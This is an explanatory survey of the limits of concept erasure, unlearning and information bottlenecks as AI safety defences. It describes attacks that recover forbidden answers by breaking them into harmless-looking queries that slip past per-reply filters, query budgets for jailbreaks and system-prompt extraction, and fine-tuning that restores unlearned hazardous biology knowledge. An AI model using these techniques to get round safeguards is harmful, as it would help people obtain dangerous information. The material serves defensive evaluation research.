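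The theorem also requires a finite set of possible inputs, each belonging clearly to one group. The eight articles meet these requirements, but a paragraph about fermentation doesn't clearly belong to one group, because it could help a baker or someone growing a dangerous microbe. Designing an eraser also requires knowing how likely each input is, and a language model's knowledge doesn't come as a list of labelled items with known probabilities.

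*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* compares erasure methods on small artificial data sets where the limit is known. Older methods that remove only linear traces of a concept kept most of the other information but also left a lot of information about the concept. Two older non-linear methods erased the concept but lost much of the other information. The paper's own method reached the limit when the groups matched. When they didn't, it still erased the concept but lost somewhat more of the other information. The method also removed information about religion from an OpenAI model's numerical representations of online comments, and a classifier that used these representations to detect toxic comments became only slightly less accurate. For real data like this, the probabilities were estimates, so the guarantee was no longer exact.

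### When the useful task depends on the hazard

Describing the loss as 1 bit out of 3 treats all bits as equally useful, which can understate the harm. If the system records a request for the article on baking bread only as "pair 3", it may return the article on growing a dangerous microbe instead. And if the useful task is to identify hazardous articles, perfect erasure makes it impossible, even though two thirds of the information remains.

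Most useful tasks fall between these extremes. Suppose half the articles in a larger archive are hazardous, and the task is to say whether an experiment needs a high-containment laboratory. The right answer, Y, is yes for 90% of the hazardous articles and 10% of the harmless ones. After perfect erasure of A, whether an article is hazardous, the representation can carry at most H(Y|A) = 0.47 bits of the 1 bit of information in Y.

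That figure understates the loss in accuracy. Once the hazard is gone from the representation, any predictor that uses it must predict yes equally often for hazardous and harmless articles. If it predicts yes for half of each group, it is wrong about at least 40% of each. Predicting yes more or less often moves errors from one group to the other without reducing the total. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 60%, compared with 90% from knowing only which articles are hazardous and 50% from tossing a coin.

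*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a general lower limit of this kind on the combined error of two groups, which holds whatever method removes the group attribute. It also proves weaker limits for partial removal. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) states that if the target depends appreciably on the hidden attribute, making the representation independent of that attribute must make predictions worse. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao and Dan, 2020) describes which combinations of accuracy and independence a representation can achieve.

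Much of this work is about fairness, where the attribute is something like gender, which often has little to do with the task. Some safety problems are similar. A flight booking hardly depends on the passenger's medical history, so removing that history should barely affect performance. But vaccine design depends on knowing how a pathogen infects people and evades immunity, and that knowledge would also help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. Thoroughly erasing hazardous information there will probably remove much of what an honest researcher needs.

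### Harmless answers that reveal a forbidden one

Developers can also leave the model's knowledge alone and limit what its answers reveal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied attackers who ask several questions that an innocent user might also ask, then infer a forbidden answer from the replies. A filter that checks each reply separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, also recovered secrets in a model's context from its answers to unrelated requests.

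Glukhov and colleagues score an attack by its impermissible information leakage. If the attacker gives the correct forbidden answer probability p before the exchange and p′ afterwards, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′/p)

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both multiply the probability by nine. Multiplying by p′ gives much more weight to the second rise, which leaves the attacker nearly certain. The expected leakage is this weighted quantity summed over the forbidden answers only and averaged over the model's possible replies. Mutual information would also count an attacker's growing confidence in a permitted answer.

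Glukhov and colleagues had two small models attack a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had safety filters on its inputs and outputs. The attackers had to answer 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter had classed as unsafe. These were multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers compared asking the Llama model harmless-looking questions against using PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method.

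| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage from harmless-looking questions | Leakage from PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

For comparison, an attacker who went from a blind guess among four options to certainty would score 1.4 with natural logarithms, or 2 with base-2 logarithms. The harmless-looking questions leaked more in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the Mistral chemistry test. They also drew fewer flags from the filters, averaging 0.34 per attack with Mistral in biology, against 1.15 for PAIR.

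These scores probably overstate what the large model contributed. They compare the attacker's confidence before and after the attack, so they include anything the attacker gained by breaking the question into parts and thinking about each. Picking the right option also doesn't show that the attacker could make a weapon. But the result is still evidence against relying on any defence that checks replies one at a time.

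Glukhov and colleagues analyse a defence called randomised response. The system returns the model's answer with probability t, and otherwise returns an uninformative reply, such as a blank one. To keep the expected leakage of one reply to at most ε, the developer sets t to ε divided by the worst leakage any single answer could cause. If the worst answer leaks 0.5 and the developer allows 0.05, the system answers one request in ten. Honest users gain nothing from blank replies, so they get a tenth of the original benefit.

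To keep the same guarantee against an attacker who can ask many questions, the system must answer a smaller share of requests. Glukhov and colleagues proved that k replies together leak at most kε, plus a term for the dependence between replies, which covers cases like the two cards. Even if that term is zero, keeping the total for a hundred questions within 0.05 means allowing 0.0005 for each, and the system would then answer one request in a thousand. The developer would also have to know the worst possible leakage over all questions and everything attackers might already know. This is the inference problem that Drexler found so hard to judge. The scheme is therefore more convincing as a proof that a guarantee is possible than as something a company could use.

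They also proved a trade-off that applies to every defence with such a guarantee. What an honest user learns from a reply cannot exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the permitted leakage ε,
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if one knew the answer to the attacker's question,
- whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers to the attacker's question.

Apart from the last item, this has the same form as the erasure limit rewritten as u ≤ I(Z;A) + H(X|A). A historian asking about Rome loses almost nothing under this limit, because knowing how to make a weapon would not answer the question. A vaccine researcher whose question overlaps heavily with the attacker's could lose a lot. Randomised response is much cruder than the limit requires, because a developer who applies it to every request also gives the historian blank replies.

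### How many queries does an attack need?

If a developer knew how many bits each reply leaked, they might be able to work out how many queries to allow. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for this. Let T be what the attacker wants to find out, I the number of bits that one reply carries about T, and ε the error rate that the attacker will tolerate. They state that the attacker needs at least

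N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, with attacks of three kinds: extracting the developer's hidden instructions, jailbreaking the model, and recovering text that it had unlearned. They also varied what the attacker could see. With only the model's answers, an attack took about a thousand queries. When the attacker could also see the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word, it took about a hundred, and with the model's written reasoning, a few dozen.

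For attackers who adapted each query to earlier replies, doubling the estimated leak roughly halved the number of queries needed. That relationship gives a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the measured slopes for the seven models were all between −0.97 and −1.03. Attackers who only rephrased their requests did not show this pattern, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Hiding the probabilities and the reasoning therefore looks like an easy way to slow adaptive attacks.

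The formula itself is wrong as a general lower bound. Suppose T is a fair yes-or-no fact and the system simply states it. One reply carries 1 bit, and the attacker needs one query. But for an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula demands at least ten. The proof begins correctly with Fano's inequality, which for a yes-or-no fact gives N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε). It then replaces the right-hand side with log₂(1/ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below a half, although a yes-or-no fact contains only 1 bit. What Fano's inequality actually supports is

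N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

The difference matters when setting a query limit. If each query leaks 0.1 bits and the attacker's target error rate is one in a thousand, the published formula gives a minimum of 100 queries, while the correct one gives only 10. A developer who relied on the published formula might allow 60 queries. But if the system states the fact at random on one query in ten, an attacker can reach that error rate with 59.

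The formula does hold for long secrets. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version of Fano's bound for a secret with K equally likely values:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

For a 20-digit binary code, an error rate of 1% and a leak of 0.1 bits per query, this requires at least 188 queries. The shorter formula gives 67, which is a valid lower bound but a weaker one than necessary. Hidden instructions and unlearned articles are long secrets, so the objection applies mainly to jailbreaks, where Kaneko and Baldwin treat T as a yes or no.

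The experiments don't establish the formula, because the slopes test only whether queries fall in proportion to 1/I, not whether they grow with log(1/ε). The jailbreak experiment also defines T differently from the theorem. In the theorem, T is a hidden fact that exists before the first query, while in the experiment it is whether a reply counted as a success, which anyone can tell from the reply itself. If one reply in a thousand succeeds, a reply carries about 0.011 bits about its own success, and an attack takes about a thousand tries. If one in a hundred succeeds, the figures are 0.081 bits and a hundred tries. The number of queries would therefore be nearly inversely proportional to the number of bits even if the attacker learned nothing along the way. This can't explain the whole result, since attackers who only rephrased their requests showed no such pattern, but some of the close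 agreement with the formula may come from how the experiment defines success. The estimates of I are also uncertain, because mutual information is hard to measure in long texts.

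## How can anyone check that the information is gone?

Leaks from the eight-article archive were easy to calculate because the exact probabilities were known. Nobody has the exact probabilities for a language model, so an auditor can only estimate I(Z;A) from samples, each pairing a representation Z with the true value of A. The usual estimates can give a lower bound on the size of a leak, but a safety claim needs an upper bound, which is much harder to establish.

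### What samples can prove

There are limits even to proving that a leak is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that with 50 or more samples the bound will almost never exceed

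2 ln N + 5

This figure is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits. Proving a leak of 1,000 bits would take more samples than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The proof relies on how little an auditor can learn from samples that never repeat. If an auditor draws a thousand records and all are different, there could be ten million possible records or astronomically many. Ten million equally likely records have an entropy of only about 23 bits, and mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the auditor can't safely claim a leak larger than that.

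To show that a leak is small, the auditor has to show that H(A|Z) is large, which means that even the cleverest reader of Z couldn't predict A well. Suppose A is a yes-or-no fact and Z is a list of thousands of numbers, so that no Z appears twice in the samples. A could be a coin toss unrelated to Z, or it could be fixed by an enormous table that someone filled in by tossing a coin for every possible Z. The leak is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, but the samples look the same. A method that has to work for every distribution therefore can't certify that the leak is below 1 bit. McAllester and Stratos describe lower bounds on entropy as "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", and say that nobody should be surprised if such proofs are infeasible. A real network is unlikely to contain such a random table, and an auditor can assume that it doesn't, but the certificate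 then depends on that assumption being correct.

Most estimators train a model to predict A from Z and subtract its average surprise from H(A). Another model might predict A better, so the result is only a lower bound on the leak. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (2022) makes this point and notes that limiting leakage requires an upper bound. *CLUB* (2020) offers one, but to compute it you need the exact probabilities of one variable given the other. If a neural network has to learn those probabilities, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. McAllester and Stratos prefer to estimate two entropies and subtract them. Their estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but in a test where the true value was 106 nats, it came to 104, while six other methods gave between 5 and 62.

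An estimate can fall far short of a guarantee in practice. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained with CLUB to remove gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. A classifier could still tell the gender of the altered vectors 98% of the time.

### Information that a reader can use

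Mutual information also counts information that nobody has the computing power to extract, such as the two primes behind a published product. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an enemy's plans sent in cipher, and define information relative to a class of readers, V:

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z)

Here H_V(A|Z) is the lowest average surprise about A that any reader in V can achieve after seeing Z, and H_V(A) is the lowest without seeing it. The difference, H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z), is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible reader, and is close to zero if V contains only readers that can't break the cipher.

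Usable information is much easier to check. If the readers in V are simple enough, the error in an estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and Xu and colleagues' theorem limits how far the estimate can be too high or too low. So an auditor can put an upper limit on the leak to those readers.

But computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it raises the usable information from almost nothing to a great deal. The data-processing inequality, which says that processing can't restore lost information, doesn't hold for usable information. A fact may be unreadable at one layer of a network and readable at the next because the network itself decoded it. The auditor also has to choose V, and an attacker isn't limited to that choice.

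### Equal averages

Concept erasure can be guaranteed against linear readers, which multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear reader can predict the group better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation.

One direction of the proof shows that if both groups have the same average representation, a linear reader can't do better than giving the same output every time. Its average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation, so its average output is the same for both groups. The theorem scores readers by a convex loss, such as average surprise, under which varying the output around that average can't improve the score.

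LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For a representation x with overall mean μ, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no concept has at most one such direction. Removing it therefore need not remove much else.

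Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the representations that BERT, an early language model, computes for short biographies. A standard linear classifier could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Removing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model did much more harm, raising its average prediction error on new text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Predicting text depends on grammar, so one would expect this kind of loss from the erasure bound.

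The two cards with the coin toss show what LEACE leaves behind. Heads is 1 and tails is −1 on the first card, and "agrees" is 1 and "disagrees" is −1 on the second.

| Answer | Possible representations | Average | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| No | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. Linear readers get no usable information, but a reader that multiplies the two numbers is right every time.

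Even a linear rule can be right in three cases out of four, by outputting "yes" only when the two numbers add up to more than 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of correct answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly warns about scores based on ranking. An auditor who reads "no linear classifier can detect the concept" should therefore ask how the classifier was scored. The averages are also exactly equal only in the sample used to fit the eraser, and will differ slightly in new data.

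### Readers that draw curves

Every layer of a language model is non-linear, so a guarantee against linear readers is weak. One extension is to compute many non-linear features of the representation (products, for example) and erase the concept linearly from those. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) did this with kernels, which are functions that compare two representations as if those features had been computed. After erasure, a classifier that used the same kernel as the eraser predicted gender correctly 59% of the time, but one that used the same type of kernel with different settings was right 98% of the time.

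Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' method, KRaM, trains a neural network to transform the vectors instead of using a fixed feature list. The network pushes apart items that share a label until distance no longer indicates the label. This alone would spread out the whole cloud of vectors, and a curved boundary might still separate the groups, so the training also penalises changes in the cloud's volume. KRaM measures volume by rate-distortion, the number of bits needed to describe the vectors to a given precision. Unlike earlier methods, it can remove quantities and sets of scores as well as categories.

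The table shows how several erasure methods performed on word vectors when tested with a non-linear classifier. Alignment is the overlap between each word's nearest neighbours before and after erasure.

| Method | Accuracy at predicting gender | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100% | 1.00 |
| RLACE (linear) | 95.5% | 0.93 |
| INLP (linear) | 86.3% | 0.85 |
| Kernel erasure | 63.5% | 0.62 |
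| FaRM (earlier rate-distortion method) | 53.9% | 0.65 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 |
| Random vectors | 50.2% | 0.50 |

After KRaM, the information could be recovered at close to chance accuracy, but the word vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.48. The loss was smaller when KRaM removed race from representations of tweets, with accuracy at judging sentiment falling from 75.5% to 72.4%.

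One classifier's accuracy of 52.6% is little evidence of how another classifier would do. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested KRaM and other existing methods against a range of non-linear readers. In their two main comparisons, even the best of those methods left readers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, brought the readers close to chance by minimising a measure of dependence that is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. But they have to estimate that measure from samples, so their result still shows only that particular readers failed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against all non-linear readers, but the guarantee also assumes independence, which somebody would have to verify.

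Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every non-linear classifier from recovering a concept would destroy the representation, unless the erasure method uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the concept is encrypted in the representation, and the method would have to break the encryption to find it.

### Why a wrong answer proves little

Checking a model's weights is harder still. An auditor can ask the model questions or train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. If either method finds the information, it is there, but it may still be there if both fail, because a probe can only detect what the model computes for a particular prompt. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on hazardous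 prompts. Probes on RMU models do badly, but jailbreaks still extract the knowledge.

Two models can also behave alike but differ in what they retain, so questions alone may not show whether the information is gone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained models to match the outputs of a model that had never learned the target material. Afterward, the material was easy to teach again to a model that had once learned it, but much harder to teach to one that had started from random weights.

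Fine-tuning is a stronger test because it can undo whatever keeps the model from using the information. But fine-tuning on the forgotten facts would teach them to the model again, so Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on some of the facts and tested it on others.

They start from a strict definition. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, then U removes the answer only if

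I(U(θ);Y) = 0

If a model has fully unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the founding year were 1949. Nobody can compute this difference for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If it could answer those, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

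They ran this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three unlearning methods, each tuned to reduce the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain text and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording. For facts the model had learned in its original training, accuracy after the attack was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. That figure includes lucky guesses, but it still represents most of the knowledge. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, for example, 88% of that would be about 70%, which is a little over four-fifths of the way from the 25% expected by guessing to the original score. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one test on historical dates, RMU ruined the model's accuracy on other material, and retraining still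 recovered the dates.

Results differed for made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still failed, but the recovery figure for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have come close to removing the information. Experimenters who plant facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them may overestimate how well unlearning works, although this evidence comes from only one data set.

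Deeb and Roger also checked that their attack could find information they knew was there. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide them. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83% on the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the attack could miss facts that a model hides one by one in separate places. The attack also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which nobody can split into independent parts.

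### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some recovery tests exaggerate what a model has retained. They fine-tuned a small model on questions about fictitious authors invented after the model's release. Its accuracy rose on questions it hadn't trained on, even though it could not have known the answers. Presumably it had learned patterns in how the questions were written.

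Prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that puts 100 optimised tokens (words or word fragments) in front of each question. Those tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, and the answers the attack recovered amount to about 1,430 by the researchers' estimate. The prompt could therefore have held the answers, but this doesn't show that it did. The attack's optimiser saw fewer than ten of the roughly 1,300 questions, so it is hard to believe that it copied the answers wholesale into the prompt.

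More worryingly, their results depended on question format. With the attack prompt, an unlearned model answered 54% of hazardous biology questions correctly when it picked a letter, but only 26% when it had to write out the answer. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, warns of the opposite error, that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning has worked.

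None of this is a defense of methods that fail after very light fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%, after training on five examples of unrelated material. Five unrelated examples can't teach a model that much biology, so the information must still have been in the model.

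Newer tests add a comparison to avoid counting re-taught facts as recovered ones. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle both images and text, uses one set of facts in the attack and another to measure recovery. It also applies the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the target facts, and counts only the difference between the two models as recovery.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the unlearning methods that look best before fine-tuning tend to be the ones that fine-tuning reverses most. In one case, a method had badly damaged a model called Zephyr. Fine-tuning raised Zephyr's score on the forgotten material by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. TRIAGE attributes the gain on forgotten material to partial repair of a broken model rather than recovery of specific knowledge. This distinction matters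 for judging how precise the method was, but less for safety, because an attacker who repairs the model gets the hazardous answers either way.

Comparing methods by how much their scores rise after an attack can also mislead, because a score can't rise much if the method barely lowered it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore applies Deeb and Roger's attack to versions of each model that start with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts.

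### Checks for a claim of "below the threshold"

No test on samples can establish that a model is below an information threshold for every possible attacker. A developer can make a narrower claim, about attackers with stated abilities and a stated budget, and should be able to answer these questions about it:

- Which readers does the figure cover, and is it an upper bound for them? A figure from a trained predictor means "at least this much".
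- Did the auditors use new data, and readers of a different kind from those used to build the defence?
- Did they retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on independent ones, with a serious search for the best training settings?
- Did a model that never learned the facts get the same retraining, and how much information could the attack itself have supplied?
- Does the test find information that the auditors deliberately hid in a model?
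- Do the results hold when the model has to write its answers as well as choose them, and when someone stores its weights at lower precision?
- How much general ability did the model have before and after the attack?
- What was the worst result for any kind of input, as well as the average?

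## Do bottlenecks inside a network make it harder to attack?

An information bottleneck keeps only the information a network needs for its task. Researchers hoped it would protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, but most of the protection disappeared under stronger attacks. Some researchers have also put related designs into language models. These designs do better against the attacks their developers chose, but several limit information much less than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

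### The price of a bit

Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and Z the code, the short representation that the bottleneck passes on. Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, write the aim as a budget:

maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ C

The code should carry as much information as possible about the answer, but at most C bits about the input. In practice, developers set a price instead of a budget:

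maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

Here β is the penalty for each bit the code carries about the input. If β is zero, the network can keep everything without penalty. If β is 1 or more, the best code is a constant that ignores the input, because Z gets all its information about Y from X, so I(Z;Y) can't exceed I(X;Z). The objective therefore never rises above zero, which a constant code achieves.

Useful values of β lie in between. Suppose β is 0.01 and the task is to sort images into ten equally common classes. Naming the class takes 3.32 bits, so a code that contains only the class scores 3.32 − 0.03 = 3.29. Each additional bit of detail would lower the score by 0.01.

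A training algorithm can't compute this objective directly. It would need p(y|z), the true probability of each answer given the code, and p(z), how often each code occurs across all inputs. In 2017, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues got round this with the variational information bottleneck, which uses a stand-in for each. A small decoder network supplies q(y|z), and a fixed bell curve r(z) replaces p(z). Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, set out the two resulting bounds, which amount to:

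I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

E means an average over the data. KL(p ‖ r), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/r) over samples from p. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and both bounds follow from this. Using q lowers the first expression by the average of KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)), and using r raises the second by KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)). Since H(Y) doesn't depend on the network, training can minimise

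E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

The first term penalises wrong answers and the second charges for information.

The charge only makes sense because the code is noisy. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, then draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. If r has mean 0 and spread 1, the charge for one number is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

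in nats. A number with mean 0 and spread 1 is pure noise and costs nothing. A number with mean 2 and spread 0.1 carries a fairly precise signal and costs about 5.5 bits.

This penalty could be useful to a safety auditor. Most estimates of mutual information give only lower bounds, but here the designers chose the form of the noise, so they know p(z|x) exactly. The average penalty, measured on enough data, is therefore an upper bound on I(X;Z). If a safety-relevant fact A can reach the code only through the input, it is also an upper bound on I(Z;A).

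The bound is an average over ordinary inputs. Attackers send unusual ones, and the objective doesn't control how the encoder treats those. The bound also no longer holds if someone turns off the noise when using the model.

### Why a short code looked like a defence

A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of test images in ten classes, takes up 24,576 bits before compression. Identifying its class takes only 3.32 bits. One might expect a bottleneck with room for little besides the class to block the tiny changes in an adversarial example. According to Hua and colleagues, Fischer argued in 2020 that networks are vulnerable because they retain too much information about their training data.

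Early results supported this. Alemi and colleagues reported in 2017 that their bottleneck made classifiers more robust. In 2020, Fischer and Alemi tested a variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck, which replaces r(z) with a separate bell curve for each class, so the network is penalized only for information in the code beyond the class. They reported that it could beat adversarial training with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

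Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, means attacking a network while it learns and teaching it to classify the attacked images correctly. This usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered images. The bottleneck seemed to offer at least as much protection without the loss of accuracy, which would have been a remarkable result, although nobody had clearly explained how it could do this.

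### What stronger attacks found

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) repeated these tests with stronger attacks. Alemi, who had worked on both earlier papers, was a co-author.

The first experiments used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and a bottleneck of 256 numbers. All the networks correctly classified between 98.2% and 98.9% of unaltered digits. The bottleneck networks did much better than ordinary ones under an attack that takes a single step along the gradient.

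An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier should be right more than about 10% of the time under such an attack. The bottleneck networks scored higher than that, so the attack must have been failing to find images that would fool them.

The researchers then used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random alteration and takes many small steps. They allowed 40 steps and a maximum change of 0.2 per pixel, and repeated the attack from more and more starting points. With enough starting points, accuracy fell to zero. With a maximum change of 0.1, they could make the bottleneck networks less robust than undefended networks.

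On CIFAR-10, some networks with no defence scored higher against a common 20-step version of PGD than the 45.8% that other researchers had reported for an adversarially trained network. The attack was clearly a poor measure of robustness for these networks.

Korshunova and colleagues ran a sequence of three stronger attacks, with up to 200 steps and ten restarts, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Undefended networks had 0% accuracy under these attacks. Networks with the conditional entropy bottleneck varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The best one was 15.8% accurate under attack and more than 90% accurate on unaltered images.

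The cause was largely gradient obfuscation. When the researchers plotted the best network's error around a test image, the surface was mostly flat, whereas adversarially trained networks typically have smooth surfaces that aren't flat.

The remaining 15.8% may not reflect real robustness. It comes from the luckiest of many training runs, and the researchers say that imperfect attacks may explain some of the variation. They chose their attacks to cope with obfuscation, but these were general-purpose methods, and an attack designed for this bottleneck might do better. Still, some of the bottleneck networks clearly beat the undefended ones under the strongest attacks anyone had tried on them. Korshunova and colleagues call their results inconclusive on whether bottlenecks help at all.

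### Useful features can be fragile

Obfuscation explains why the early results looked good, but not why the compression failed to protect the networks. An attacker only needs to change the 3.32 bits that identify the class, and any useful bottleneck has to let those bits through. How easily an attacker can change them depends on which features of the image the network uses to determine them.

Korshunova and colleagues studied this with a toy problem, predicting a label, plus or minus, from two numbers. The first number is between 0 and 10 for plus and between −10 and 0 for minus, so its sign always gives the label, and flipping that sign usually takes a large change. The second is between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label nine times in ten. The ideal code holds one bit, the sign of the first number, because the second number adds no information about the label once that sign is known.

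The bottleneck they trained used both numbers anyway, which made it vulnerable to an attack that shifted the second number by 1. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the training algorithm and the approximations in the objective, but don't know which is right.

In that problem, a perfect bottleneck would at least have been robust. A second toy problem, taken from earlier work, is more worrying. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features averages 0.3 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is a poor guide, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can make the weak features average 0.3 in the wrong direction, but cannot flip the sign of the strong one.

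Suppose the code has room for exactly one bit. Storing the strong feature gives 0.71 bits of information about the label, while storing the sign of the weak features' average gives about 0.99 bits. Both options use the same capacity, so the objective favours the second, even though it is more fragile. The objective rewards features for predicting the label but not for being hard to change.

The network that Korshunova and colleagues trained on this problem resisted the attack better than an ordinary linear classifier, but only when they left the noise on. So noise may offer some protection here that compression alone doesn't.

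### Bottlenecks with adversarial training

Hua and colleagues later tried to make the bottleneck choose better features by adding random noise to the features and penalising the network when its answers change from one sample of the noise to another. On CIFAR-10, their version kept 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary variational bottleneck.

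They also checked for obfuscation, for instance by confirming that attackers with access to the network did better than attackers without it. Their own method passed this check, but the ordinary bottleneck failed it in their results. A one-step attack cut the bottleneck's accuracy to 39.4% without access to the network, but only to 41.9% with access. Hua and colleagues describe the Carlini–Wagner attack as adaptive, but it is a strong attack that was not designed for bottlenecks.

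An adversarially trained network resisted attack much better, keeping 61.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 35.9% for Hua and colleagues' bottleneck method. The bottleneck method was more accurate on unaltered images, at 91.8% compared with 85.4%. Hua and colleagues suggest combining the two in future work.

*InfoAT* (2022) is one attempt to build the bottleneck principle into adversarial training. Zhai and Zhang's method is called "adversarial" because a second network estimates I(X;Z) while the encoder is trained to lower the estimate, not because it uses adversarial training. Estimates of this kind are lower bounds, so the encoder can reduce its penalty by encoding information in a form the second network misses instead of discarding it. Zhai and Zhang report that their networks were most robust when β was set near the point where extra bits stop improving prediction much, but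 they tested with general gradient-based attacks.

A more recent combination is much more robust. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which a small "student" network learns from a large, adversarially trained "teacher". The student is trained on attacked images to make its internal features more like the teacher's. The paper adds a second teacher trained only on unaltered images.

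| Method on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robust teacher | 83.3% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Robust teacher and clean teacher | 84.0% | 54.8% | 51.9% |

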